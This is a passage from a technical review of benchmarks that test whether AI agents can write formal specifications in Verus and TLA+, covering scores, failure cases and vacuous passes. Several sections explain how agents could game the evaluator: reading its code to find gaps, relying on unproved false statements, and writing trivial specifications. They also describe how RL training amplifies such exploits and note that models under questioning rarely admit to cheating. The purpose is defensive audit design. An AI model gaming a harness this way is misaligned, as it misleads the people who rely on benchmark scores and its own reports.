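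For any test, `post_spec` returns either true or false, so Verus should not be able to prove both that `post_spec` accepts the test and that it rejects it.

| Acceptance verifies | Rejection verifies | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The specification accepts the test |
| no | yes | The specification rejects the test |
| no | no | Undecided, so run the compiled version |
| yes | yes | Something behind the proofs is false |

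If both verify, the cause is almost certainly a false statement that was accepted without proof, or very rarely a bug in the verifier. Either way, none of the file's proofs can be trusted, including those for other tests.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the evaluator as running Verus on both files for each test, so that version already produces the information needed to detect when both succeed. None of their six outcomes covers this case, but adding a seventh would be a small change. An evaluator that stops after proving acceptance would not detect it.

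This comparison catches only some false statements. If an unproved claim affects acceptance but not rejection, and the solver can't find a valid proof of rejection for a test, only the acceptance check succeeds and the result looks normal. To catch more false statements, the harness can have Verus try to prove `false` at each assertion, which should always fail. It can also run the compiled specification on a sample of tests that the proofs have already decided and look for disagreements.

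### Letting agents read the evaluator

Agarwal and colleagues give agents a readable copy of the evaluator's source code. This should prevent some failures unrelated to understanding the problem. An agent that has read the code knows that the evaluator will run its specification if the proofs are inconclusive, so it has less reason to weaken a correct condition that Z3 cannot handle. It can also see how the evaluator inserts a test case and what happens after a timeout.

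An agent can find the evaluator's gaps by reading the same code, which shows what the shape check compares, which proof the evaluator considers first and how long the evaluator waits. Even an agent that isn't planning to cheat may, under pressure to finish, settle for whatever it knows the evaluator will accept.

Hiding the code from the agent would give only limited protection because the repository is public. A future model may know it from training, and an agent with internet access could download it. Publishing the code also lets outside researchers find faults in the evaluator. It is sensible to keep only the hidden tests secret and design every other safeguard to work even if the agent knows about it. It is hard to tell whether Verus-SpecGym meets that standard while screening for unproved statements is undocumented.

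Nobody has measured how much it helps to give agents the evaluator's source code, and Agarwal and colleagues report no experiment without it. One could give half of the agents the code and the other half a written description of how the evaluator behaves, then compare their scores and how often their logs show cheating. If the description worked as well, there would be little reason to include the code.

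### When the score becomes a training reward

Verus-SpecGym could also serve as a training environment, with the test result as the reward. This makes every gap in the harness more serious, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns a high reward.

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models in this way to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. An LLM proposed inputs, and the researchers ran each program on them to get the correct outputs. The LLM then altered those outputs to produce negative tests, about 12 per program on average. A candidate specification is rewarded in stages and must pass each stage to reach the next.

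| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer contains a Dafny file | 0.05 |
| The file compiles | 0.15 |
| The program verifies against the specification | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects altered outputs | 0.50 × the share rejected |

One example is a program that returns the largest element of an array, or -1 if the array is empty. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the altered outputs are 14, 100 and 3, and for the empty array the altered output is 99. A specification that covers only non-empty arrays and requires a result no smaller than any element rejects only the 3, so it earns 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/4 = 0.625. Also requiring the result to be an element of the array excludes 14 and 100 and raises the reward to 0.875. To earn the last 0.125, the specification must also cover the empty array.

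Without further rules, a postcondition that is always true would earn a reward of 0.50 because it verifies. A serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify earns only 0.20, so a model could learn to write trivial specifications instead. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero reward for trivial specifications, unproved assumptions, and any change to the program.

Without the verification stage, the share of negative tests rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the share of programs that verified fell below the 1.7% the model had achieved before reinforcement learning. This is expected from a reward based only on negative tests, since a postcondition that is always false rejects all of them. Another part of the reward has to penalise specifications that are too strong.

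Verus-SpecBench uses valid inputs and correct outputs to keep agents from gaming the tests, but how the reward combines the four groups of tests also matters. An average problem has 158 tests that a specification should accept and 76 that it should reject. If the reward were the share of tests passed, a specification whose two functions always return true would score about 68%. The benchmark's all-or-nothing rule gives it zero, but also gives zero to a nearly correct specification, so a weak model would have little to learn from. A compromise would give no reward until a specification accepts everything it should, and then reward it for the share of negative tests it rejects.

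Training also gives rare exploits many chances to appear. Huang and colleagues sampled eight candidates per program over 20 rounds of training on roughly 4,400 programs, which makes about 700,000 submissions. An exploit that turned up once in 10,000 submissions would occur some 70 times. The training method then scores each candidate relative to the others in its group of eight:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

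Suppose seven candidates compile but don't verify, scoring 0.20 each, and the eighth scores 1.0 through an exploit. The mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation about 0.26, so the exploit gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. The update then makes the exploit more likely.

Hidden tests also lose some of their value during training. The model never sees them, but over many rounds the reward reveals which conditions they check. A model could learn to omit the length condition in problems like 1197D, because including it never increases the reward. Evaluating the trained model on other problems would not expose this if their tests had the same gap.

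Measures that are not part of the reward are a better safeguard. Huang and colleagues used one such measure, which was how often a generated specification was provably at least as strong as a reference. On a separate set of contest programs, their largest model's rate rose from 2.9% to 5.9%, while the share of negative tests it rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. The improvement was therefore more than a better fit to one kind of test. However, the negative tests come from the program itself, so if the program has a bug, the reward favours a specification that describes the bug.

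Models that learn to cheat during training may also go on to misbehave in more serious ways. InternetUA's report mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models did so.

### An audit before publishing scores

A benchmark's developers can find many of these faults before they publish any scores. An audit could proceed as follows.

1. **Submit trivial specifications.** Two functions that always return true should pass every valid input and correct output and fail everything else. Two that always return false should do the reverse. The unfilled skeleton should fail to compile. Any other result points to a fault in the harness or the test data.
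2. **Submit files that break the rules.** One should contain a false statement without a proof, and others should have an altered type or check function. The harness should reject each of them and report why. If the false statement gets through, all the scores that depended on proofs are in doubt.
3. **Rescore in a clean container.** Copy only `solve.rs` from each finished attempt into a new container with no network and a fresh checker. A changed verdict may mean that the agent tampered with its environment, but it can also come from a solver timeout, so borderline cases need several runs.
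4. **Read a sample of transcripts.** An LLM monitor can search all the logs, and people should read the runs it flags along with a random sample of the rest.

The monitor also needs testing. AISI ran its monitor on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it missed, and revised it repeatedly to reduce false alarms. Asking the agent about its behavior cannot replace the monitor. When AISI questioned models about runs in which they had attempted to cheat, the models described the action as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

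The size of the sample limits what the audit can establish. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 452 tasks. If reviewers read 100 of those transcripts at random and found no gaming, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Counting 3% of its successes as failures would lower its score from 77.8% to about 75.5%, which would not change the ranking. To compare two models only a point or two apart, reviewers would have to read many more transcripts. Tasks that an agent passed by gaming should count as failures, and publishing the score before and after this correction would show how much gaming had raised it.

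## Reading the scores and the failures behind them

Agarwal and colleagues published Verus-SpecBench results for six models in May 2026. Pass@1 is the share of the 581 problems on which a single attempt produced a specification that passed every test case. The second column of scores counts specifications that accepted everything they should, even if they also accepted things they should have rejected. The last four columns give the average share of test cases passed in each bucket.

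| Model | Pass@1 | Accepts all it should | Valid inputs | Invalid inputs | Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% | 92.6% | 90.9% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% | 87.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% | 70.5% | 67.1% | 65.8% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% | 35.0% | 32.9% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
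| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 37.8% | 34.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% | 37.5% | 35.0% | 29.7% | 28.8% |

The last three are open models, whose weights anyone can download. With 581 problems, sampling error alone can move a score by about four points in either direction. Gemini's lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the three open models could easily change with a different sample of problems.

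All six models are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published Verus-SpecBench scores for their successors. Results on related tasks suggest that the scores are well out of date. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formally verified mathematical proofs, four systems had reached 100% by October 29, 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5. ProofBench does not test whether a model can write a specification, so it can't be used to estimate these systems' scores on Verus-SpecBench, but the best of them would very likely beat 77.8%.

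### What the partial scores hide

Two models with the same bucket average of 90% can have very different Pass@1 scores. A model that fails a tenth of the test cases on every problem has a Pass@1 of zero, while one that fails every case on a tenth of the problems and passes everything else could have a Pass@1 as high as 90%.

Comparing the four averages helps distinguish these failures. A file that doesn't compile fails in all four buckets. Opus 4.6's averages lie within five points of each other, which suggests that it failed many problems because its files didn't compile. GPT-5.3-Codex did much worse on incorrect outputs (76.6%) than on correct ones (87.8%), which points to postconditions that compile but are too weak.

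*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compilation failures can distort such averages. It evaluated 13,716 files, each containing a Verus specification and proof that an LLM-based system had written for a program. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the share of files that passed Verus's type checks by 41.2 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and 37.4 for GPT-4o. These two models also had the largest gains on the test cases. But on tasks where a model's files passed the type checks under both prompts, the gain was at most 6.2 points for correct outputs and 9.0 for incorrect ones. Much of the apparent improvement in the specifications' meaning therefore came from more files passing the type checks.

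Scores based only on the cases to accept don't show whether specifications also reject invalid inputs and incorrect outputs. GPT-5.3-Codex leads Opus 4.6 by almost 18 points on the cases to accept, but by less than 7 when rejection also counts. Among the open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Kimi K2.6 on all four bucket averages and on the cases to accept, but Kimi solved more problems, 148 to 141.

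### Three runs of one model

Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on the whole benchmark. It scored 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%. It solved 439 problems (75.6%) at least once and 202 (34.8%) all three times. From these figures one can work out the rest:

| Successful runs out of three | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 202 | 34.8% |
| Two | 147 | 25.3% |
| One | 90 | 15.5% |
| None | 142 | 24.4% |

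The total score was nearly the same between runs, but the outcome changed on 237 problems, or 41% of the benchmark, so a stable score does not mean that the model reliably solves the same problems.

If the model solved each problem either every time or never, it would solve about 57% at least once and the same 57% every time. If it had the same 57% chance on every problem, it would solve about 92% at least once and only 18% every time. The real results lie between these extremes, so some problems are much easier for the model than others, but luck plays a large part in whether it solves many of them.

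The 75.6% is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three specifications is right. The benchmark uses hidden tests for this. A developer with three conflicting specifications has no such tests, and would have to read all three or find a case where they disagree and decide what the answer should be. For someone who plans to generate one specification and rely on it, the relevant figure is 57%. The model was consistently right on 34.8% of the benchmark.

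Chance also affects comparisons of which problems different models solve. At least one of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 solved 486 problems. All three solved 214, and Gemini alone solved 84. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that choosing the best answer from several models could bring meaningful gains. That is true of adding Gemini, but the case for combining the other two is weaker. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 solved 402 problems between them, and any two of GPT-5.3-Codex's three runs solved 409 on average, so a second run of GPT-5.3-Codex added about as many problems as Opus did.

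### Causes of failure

A specification can fail because it doesn't compile, because the agent ran out of money or time, or because its meaning is wrong. The published scores only partly separate these causes. The table below shows the percentages as numbers of problems, and its last column includes every file that didn't compile.

| Model | Solved | Passed all cases to accept, failed a case to reject | Failed a case to accept |
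|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 452 | 27 | 102 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 336 | 109 | 136 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 297 | 44 | 240 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 148 | 21 | 412 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 141 | 44 | 396 |
| GLM-5.1 | 125 | 19 | 437 |

For the open models, Agarwal and colleagues found that compile and syntax errors were the most common outcome in several buckets, so these models' low scores are weak evidence of how well they interpret the problems. If a specification uses parts of Verus that `exec_spec` doesn't support, it fails before it can be tested for whether it accounts for the word "leftmost".

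GPT-5.3-Codex is the only model for which the paper gives a count of compile failures. Of its 245 unsuccessful specifications, 54 did not compile. Another 109 accepted every valid input and correct output but failed on an invalid input or incorrect output, so nearly all of these were probably too weak. The remaining 82 compiled but failed on at least one valid input or correct output. Some of those were too strong, and others may have crashed or run out of time. A test suite without negative cases would have missed the group of 109, which is more than half of the failures that compiled.

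Nobody has reported how many attempts ran out of budget. They may be counted as compile errors, because an agent that is cut off can leave behind an empty function or half a formula. This matters to a buyer because more money would fix an unfinished specification but not one based on a misreading of the problem. Someone could use the published logs to count the attempts that ended without a submission.

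### Scores by difficulty

All the models did worse on problems with higher Codeforces ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 90% of the problems rated below 900, 84% of those between 900 and 1200, 62% of those between 1800 and 2100, and 50% of those between 2400 and 2700. GPT-5.3-Codex's solve rate fell from 73% to 27% over the same range. The open models solved almost none of the problems rated above 2100. The hardest groups contain few problems, so their percentages are imprecise.

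This pattern needs explanation because the rating measures how hard a problem is to solve, which the agent does not have to do. Harder problems probably also have more complicated guarantees about the input and conditions on the output. The agent may also need part of the solution when the direct way of checking an answer is too slow to run.

The easy problems are more informative. The best model still failed on 10% to 16% of them, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that writing specifications is hard for reasons other than the difficulty of the algorithm. That is plausible, but some of these failures are due to bad luck on a single attempt, and a few of the tasks may be faulty.

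The overall score also depends on the mix of problems. Half the problems are rated 1200 or lower, so the 77.8% mostly reflects performance on easy ones. The same model would score lower on a later version of the benchmark that had more hard problems.

### Can a model that codes the solution also specify it?

The finding that agents often fail to specify problems they can code is based on one figure for GPT-5.3-Codex, 153 out of 187 (81.8%), from a narrow selection of problems.

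Agarwal and colleagues began with the 245 problems for which the model had written a wrong specification. They kept the 197 with exactly one correct output for every input, because comparing a program's output with a recorded answer is fair only when no other answer is correct. The model's Python program passed the tests on 153 of the 187 remaining problems that had coding results.

The 81.8% is the model's coding success rate on problems chosen because its specification had failed, and there is no matching rate for problems it specified correctly. The figure is still strong evidence that specifying was harder for this model than coding. Of the 489 problems with a single correct output, it specified 292 correctly. For its coding success rate to be equally low, its programs would have had to fail on about 153 of those 292, or more than half. They failed on only 18% of the problems it had specified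 incorrectly, and it would be very odd if the model coded worse on the ones it had specified correctly.

The published figure doesn't show whether specification is a separate skill from coding. If GPT-5.3-Codex could also code about 82% of the 292 problems, a correct specification would not help predict whether the model could code the problem, and the two abilities would look independent. If it could code 99% of them, the abilities would be closely related, with specification the more demanding. Testing the model's code on the 292 problems would help decide between these possibilities.

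Three other things weaken the comparison.

The first is luck. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 103 of the 245 problems in one of its other two runs, which means many of these failures do not show a lasting inability. But even if all 103 were among the 153 problems it could code, it would still have coded 50 correctly without ever specifying them correctly in three attempts.

The second is that the model wrote its programs in Python, which is far more common in training data than Verus, and some of its specifications failed only because they did not compile. That can account for at most 54 of the 153. For at least the other 99 problems, the model wrote a correct program and a specification that compiled but failed the tests.

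Third, a specification has more ways to fail. A program is tested only on valid inputs, whereas a specification also has to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Rejecting them is part of specifying a program, so this difference doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does suggest a better control. The model could write two ordinary Python functions, one to validate inputs and one to check outputs, which would be run on the same hidden tests. If it did well, most of the difficulty would come from Verus. CodeSpecBench suggests that it would still struggle, since models there did worse on specifications than on programs even though both were in Python.

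GPT-5.3-Codex also did worse on the 92 problems with several correct outputs, which the coding comparison leaves out. It wrote a correct specification for 44 of them (48%), compared with 60% of the other problems.

### Not both even

Problem 1051B asks for pairs of integers with no common factor greater than 1. For the range from l = 3 to r = 6, one correct answer is (3, 4) and (5, 6).

GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition checks that the numbers lie in the right range, that no number appears twice, and that there are enough pairs. For the common factor, it has this line:

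```
p.a % 2 != 0 || p.b % 2 != 0
```

The postcondition requires at least one of the two numbers to be odd. This is necessary for them to be coprime, since two even numbers share the factor 2, but it isn't sufficient, because numbers can share other factors. Two of the hacks for l = 3 and r = 6 produced the output (3, 6) and (4, 5). The postcondition accepts it because 3 is odd, although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3.

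Verus could certify an incorrect program against this postcondition. One such program pairs the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. Each pair adds up to l + r, which is odd because the range holds an even number of integers, so one member of each pair is odd. The program therefore meets the postcondition on every valid input, but on the numbers from 3 to 6 it prints the wrong answer above.

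A correct condition needs only a short recursive function. Euclid's algorithm replaces (a, b) with (b, a mod b) until the second number is zero. The first number is then the greatest common divisor. For 6 and 3, it reaches (3, 0) in one step, so the greatest common divisor is 3 and the pair fails the condition. Even for numbers near the limit of 10¹⁸, the algorithm takes fewer than a hundred steps.

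### The missing shared point

The input to problem 1028C is a list of n rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. In every valid input, some n − 1 of the rectangles share a point, and the program has to find a point with integer coordinates that lies in at least n − 1 of them.

GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that check the number of rectangles and the limits on their coordinates. Neither included the promise. A hack exposes this with three rectangles stacked above each other with gaps between them:

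| Rectangle | Horizontal extent | Vertical extent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| B | 0 to 2 | 4 to 6 |
| C | 0 to 2 | 8 to 10 |

Each rectangle is valid by itself, but no two touch, so no point lies in two of the three. If the precondition allows this input, correct programs fail verification, as they do with the list of 100 different sticks in problem 1027C. Agarwal and colleagues note that the promise is also the key fact needed to prove any solution correct.

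The promise is awkward to write as executable code. The direct version requires that a point with the required property exists. Since coordinates run from −10⁹ to 10⁹, the compiled check could have to try about 4 × 10¹⁸ points. A better version requires that, for some rectangle k, the others overlap. They overlap exactly when their largest left edge is no greater than their smallest right edge, and the same holds for their bottom and top edges. Without C, the largest bottom edge is 4 and the smallest top edge is 2, so A and B do not overlap. Leaving out A or B instead also leaves rectangles that do not overlap, so the precondition rejects the input.

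The two highest scorers on the benchmark made the same omission, so a developer who compared their preconditions on this input would have been falsely reassured to see them agree.

### Thirteen points

Problem 2074D is to count the grid points covered by a set of circles whose centres all lie on the x-axis. The stronger model failed on this problem, while a weaker one succeeded.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's postcondition cuts the circles into horizontal strips, collects the resulting intervals, sorts them, merges those that overlap, and adds up the lengths. This could work, but the long calculation contains a mistake somewhere. In one test, the postcondition rejects the correct answer, 13, for a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and a circle of radius 1 centred at 1. It also rejects 13 for five identical circles of radius 2.

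Opus 4.6 went through the points column by column instead. For a given x, the points inside one circle run from some height −h up to h, and the tallest circle at that x contains all the points of the others. So if h(x) is the greatest height at x, the column contains 2h(x) + 1 points, and the answer is the sum over all columns that any circle covers. For the two circles above, the calculation is:

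| x | Height of the large circle | Height of the small circle | h(x) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | – | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 13. The columns never overlap, so there is nothing to sort or merge.

Gemini could have caught its mistake before submission by running its specification on the worked example in the problem statement, which is identical to one of the test cases that its postcondition fails.

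Agarwal and colleagues chose these three cases to illustrate the kinds of mistakes agents make, and do not report how often each kind occurs.

### How much a pass proves

The experiments in VerusEval give some idea of how often a wrong specification passes every test. Wang and colleagues had a reference specification for each of their 762 tasks. Of the 4,749 files that Verus accepted and that passed all available test cases, they could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The other 36.8% are not necessarily wrong, because a proof attempt can fail even when two specifications are equivalent.

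A second experiment avoids this ambiguity. The researchers took specifications that were provably equivalent to the reference and changed one condition in each, for example by deleting it or replacing `n > 0` with `n >= 0`. They kept 943 altered versions that Verus had confirmed differed in meaning from the originals, and ran the tests on them.

| Change | Versions | Exposed by the tests |
|---|---|---|
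| Precondition too strong | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition too weak | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition too weak | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition too strong | 72 | 0 |

The result was zero because the correct outputs in these tests all came from a single reference program, and the altered postconditions still allowed that program's outputs. The tests therefore could not detect that the postconditions rejected other correct answers. Verus-SpecBench is less vulnerable to this problem because its hacks include correct outputs from many different programs.

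The weakened preconditions show another way errors can go undetected. In one task, the researchers deleted the condition that N is greater than 0. The altered precondition still rejected every invalid input in the suite, because each one also broke the condition that the array has length N. An invalid input is most informative when it breaks exactly one condition, but hackers have no reason to write such inputs.

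These detection rates don't carry over directly. The VerusEval suites have about 15 test cases per task, compared with 234 in Verus-SpecBench, and an agent's real mistakes may be larger and easier to spot than a single altered condition. But about a fifth of the weakened postconditions passed, so 77.8% is the share of problems for which the tests found nothing wrong with Gemini's specification, and some of those specifications may still be unfaithful.

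### Why percentages from different benchmarks do not line up

A gap between Verus-SpecBench's 77.8% and a score from another benchmark doesn't by itself show that one task is harder or one model better, because the same model's score can change a lot when only the evaluation changes. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a method for training models to write specifications. One of its base models, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, scored 0.0% on the Lean benchmark VERINA before this training. An earlier project had reported 14.7% for the same base model, using a different prompt and different scoring software.

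Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, ran a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on VERINA's 189 tasks through four pipelines that differed in their prompts, the form of the output, and the number of retries. The pipelines produced 95, 61, 29, and 0 specifications that passed the tests.

The pipeline with no passes wrote 189 specifications, and Lean's type checker accepted 173 of them. The evaluator did not extract the precondition and postcondition correctly, and all 165 recorded failures came with error messages from the harness. The lack of passes therefore does not mean that all 189 specifications were bad. Across the four pipelines, 357 of 469 recorded failures (76%) came with such messages. For the other 112, there was too little evidence to confirm that the specification was wrong.

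One of the affected tasks asks for a sorted list without duplicates. The model's specification reasonably requires strictly increasing order, no duplicates, and the same elements as the input. It scored zero on all 5 cases it should accept and all 15 it should reject, because Lean could not derive a procedure for deciding whether the formula holds on concrete values. In a published average, this score would have looked like a complete failure to understand the task.

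Missing measurements can also change a ranking. Nair and colleagues calculated how closely each specification's structure resembled the reference, but the tool they used could measure different tasks for different pipelines. One pipeline ranked second when all available measurements were counted, but last on the 32 tasks that the tool could measure for all four pipelines.

Benchmarks also differ in what counts as success. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) introduces VeriCodeBench, in which a model must cover a fixed list of requirements and write C, Java, Rust or Python code that verifies against its own specification. Zeng and colleagues require the model's code and specification to match. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research reports VeriBench coverage scores of no more than 11% for any of three agents, which are estimates by an LLM judge. An 11% on VeriBench and a 25.5% on Verus-SpecBench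 measure different quantities, so they cannot be usefully compared.

A score may cover only the postcondition, in which case a specification with a wrong precondition can still score perfectly. Nair and colleagues wrote such a specification by hand. Its postcondition classified every test output correctly, but its precondition excluded every input it was supposed to allow.

A fair comparison of two models needs the same problems, prompts, budget and harness, and several runs of each model. To compare two benchmarks, one could run the same set of models on both and check whether they rank the models in the same order, though the percentages from one still could not be compared directly with those from the other.

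## Moving from single functions to whole systems

The specification of a contest problem only has to define valid inputs and correct outputs. A database or an operating system keeps running, and its response to a request depends on earlier requests and on state the caller can't see. Several threads or machines may act at once, and the relevant code can fill many files. Some requirements also concern time, for example that a thread waiting for a lock eventually gets it. Most such software also lacks an archive of behaviour labelled right or wrong, like the one Codeforces provides for contest problems.

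### A lock in TLA+

TLA+ is a widely used language for specifying concurrent and distributed systems. A TLA+ specification lists the variables that make up a system's state, their initial values, and the steps that can change them. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, give the example of a spinlock from the operating system Asterinas. A spinlock lets only one thread at a time use some shared data, and a thread that finds the lock taken keeps trying ("spins") until it is free. In simplified form, the specification is:

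```
Init == lock = FALSE /\ pc = [t \in Threads |-> "idle"]

Start(t) ==
    /\ pc[t] = "idle"
    /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "trying"]
    /\ lock' = lock

Acquire(t) ==
    /\ pc[t] \in {"trying", "spinning"}
    /\ IF lock = FALSE
       THEN lock' = TRUE /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "locked"]
       ELSE lock' = lock /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "spinning"]

Unlock(t) ==
    /\ pc[t] = "locked"
    /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "idle"]
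    /\ lock' = FALSE

Next == \E t \in Threads : Start(t) \/ Acquire(t) \/ Unlock(t)

MutualExclusion ==
    Cardinality({t \in Threads : pc[t] = "locked"}) <= 1
```

The variable `pc` records what each thread is doing. A prime marks a value after the step, so `lock' = TRUE` means the step takes the lock. `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `\E` means "there is", and `EXCEPT` changes the entry for one thread only. `MutualExclusion` is an invariant, a property that should hold in every state. Here the property is that at most one thread holds the lock.

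The model checker TLC starts from the initial state, follows every possible step and checks the invariants in each state it reaches. It needs a finite number of states, so the user fixes the number of threads in a configuration file. With two threads, the variables have 32 possible combinations of values. Only 14 of these are reachable, and `MutualExclusion` holds in all of them. The check covers every order in which the two threads can act, which no practical set of test runs could guarantee.

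Mutual exclusion is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every thread that takes the lock later releases it. No finite recording can violate this, because the thread might still release the lock after the recording ends. The specification also needs a fairness assumption, which rules out runs where a thread remains able to take a step forever but never takes it.

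### A lock that nobody can take

Suppose an agent mistakenly writes `lock = TRUE` in the first line of this specification. The lock then starts out taken, but no thread holds it, so both threads spin forever. TLC finds nine reachable states, and `MutualExclusion` holds in all of them because no thread ever gets the lock. TLC's deadlock check doesn't catch the mistake either, because a spinning thread can always try again. The specification passes even though it describes a lock that never works, which researchers call a vacuous pass.

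A specification can also err in the other direction and allow any variable to change to any value at any time.

| Specification | Reachable states | Can a thread take the lock? | `MutualExclusion` | `lock \in {TRUE, FALSE}` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | yes | holds | holds |
| Lock starts as taken | 9 | no | holds | holds |
| Any change allowed | 32 | yes | fails | holds |

The last column is a type invariant, which only restricts the kind of value a variable can have. If TLC checks only this property, all three specifications pass, including the one that lets both threads hold the lock.

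Recordings of a real system test whether a specification is complete. A recording of a real spinlock would expose the specification in which the lock starts as taken, because the recording contains a step that this specification forbids. It would not expose the specification that allows any change, but the `MutualExclusion` invariant does, because invariants test whether a specification is sound.

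### Comparing specifications with running code

SysMoBench uses both checks. Its eleven codebases range from a 175-line distributed queue to the 5,360-line leader election code of ZooKeeper, a coordination service. An LLM-based agent receives the source code and writes a TLA+ specification, which Cheng and colleagues score at four levels. They do not score a specification at the last two levels if it has invalid syntax or run-time errors.

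The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of four LLMs from mid-2025, on the spinlock and etcd Raft. Etcd is a distributed database, and Raft is the protocol that keeps its servers in agreement. One agent wrote the specification directly, and another translated the code statement by statement.

| Level | What the score measures | Spinlock, both agents | etcd Raft, direct | etcd Raft, translated |
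|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Valid TLA+ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Runtime | Share of the specification's actions that TLC runs without errors | 100% | 25% | 67% |
| Conformance | Share of the code's actions that match the specification in recorded runs | 100% | 8% | 15% |
| Invariants | Share of required properties that hold | 100% | 69% | 92% |

None of the other three LLMs got past the runtime level on etcd Raft. In the last column, 92% of the properties hold although only 15% of the code's actions match. A specification that does very little violates few properties, so the invariant score means little without the conformance score.

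This may also help explain why the LLMs' specifications violated only 8.3% of safety properties but 41.9% of liveness properties. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to weak reasoning about time, and they found many missing or wrong fairness assumptions. But a specification in which nothing happens would produce the same pattern.

The researchers record real runs by adding logging statements to the system's code. Agents choose their own names for variables and actions, so another LLM matches these to the names in the log. The researchers tested this step by renaming and slightly restructuring specifications known to be correct, and all ten versions received perfect scores. This suggests that the matching does not cause correct specifications to fail, but it doesn't show whether incorrect ones would be caught.

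The main weakness is that people have already done much of the work. The spinlock task lists the actions that the specification must contain, such as locking, unlocking and spinning, and the details it should leave out, such as debug formatting. Deciding what to leave out is a large part of specifying a system. The scores are also for the best of five attempts, each with up to three rounds of repair. Still, the specifications reproduced known bugs in five of the systems, so even an incomplete one can be useful.

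### When the agent defines the property

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari et al., 2026) tests whether LLMs can write TLA+ specifications from an English description alone, without any source code. It collects 1,300 specifications from 13 public repositories, 403 of which have a configuration that the model checker TLC can run. An LLM's specification counts as correct if TLC, using the original configuration, finds no violation in any reachable state.

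The evaluation covers 100 of these specifications. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote valid TLA+ for 87% of them and correct TLA+ for 16%. For GPT-5, the figures were 89% and 4%. None of the three open LLMs wrote correct TLA+ for more than 1%. Across the three proprietary LLMs, the success rate fell from 25% on basic problems to 2% on harder ones. All these LLMs date from 2025 or earlier.

Many of the failures came from mismatched names. One task describes a clock that counts from 1 to 12, and its configuration refers to the specification as `HC`. An LLM called it `Spec` and added a constant that the configuration did not define, so TLC could not run it. One of the English descriptions published for this task names the variable, the initial condition and the step, but not `HC`. An LLM that had only this description and had not memorized the original could specify the clock correctly and still fail. When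 the researchers supplied the names, Claude's score rose from 16% to 26%.

Depending on what counts as a success, the combined rate for the three proprietary LLMs varies elevenfold.

| What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|
| TLC finds no violation, names supplied | 18.7% |
| TLC finds no violation, names not supplied | 10.0% |
| The specification also leaves its initial state and checks more than types | 4.0% |
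| It also fails when `TRUE` replaces the invariant | 1.7% |

The last two rows show the results of separate screens on the 30 specifications in the second row. Nine of the 30 never leave their initial state, and another nine check only a type invariant, so 18 of the 30 passes are vacuous in one of the ways the lock example illustrates.

The figure of 1.7% is harder to interpret. Replacing an invariant with `TRUE` makes the check easier, so a specification that passed before should normally pass again, but it can fail if it also uses the invariant's definition elsewhere. In the original clock specification, for example, the invariant is also the initial condition, so replacing it leaves the clock without a starting hour. The test therefore seems to measure how a specification reuses its definitions more than whether the invariant is useful. Breaking the specification's steps and checking whether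 the invariant fails would be more informative.

A more basic weakness is that the configuration only names the properties, and the LLM defines them. If the configuration requires `MutualExclusion`, an agent can define it as `TRUE`. None of the 30 passes was that blatant, but the type-only invariants come close. SysMoBench avoids this by supplying the properties itself.

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, tested 30 LLMs with up to four prompt styles. The open LLMs passed TLC in 8.6% of runs with one style and in none with the other three. But the zeros came from file conflicts and missing modules in the test setup, so the study can't show which style works best.

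### System calls in a kernel

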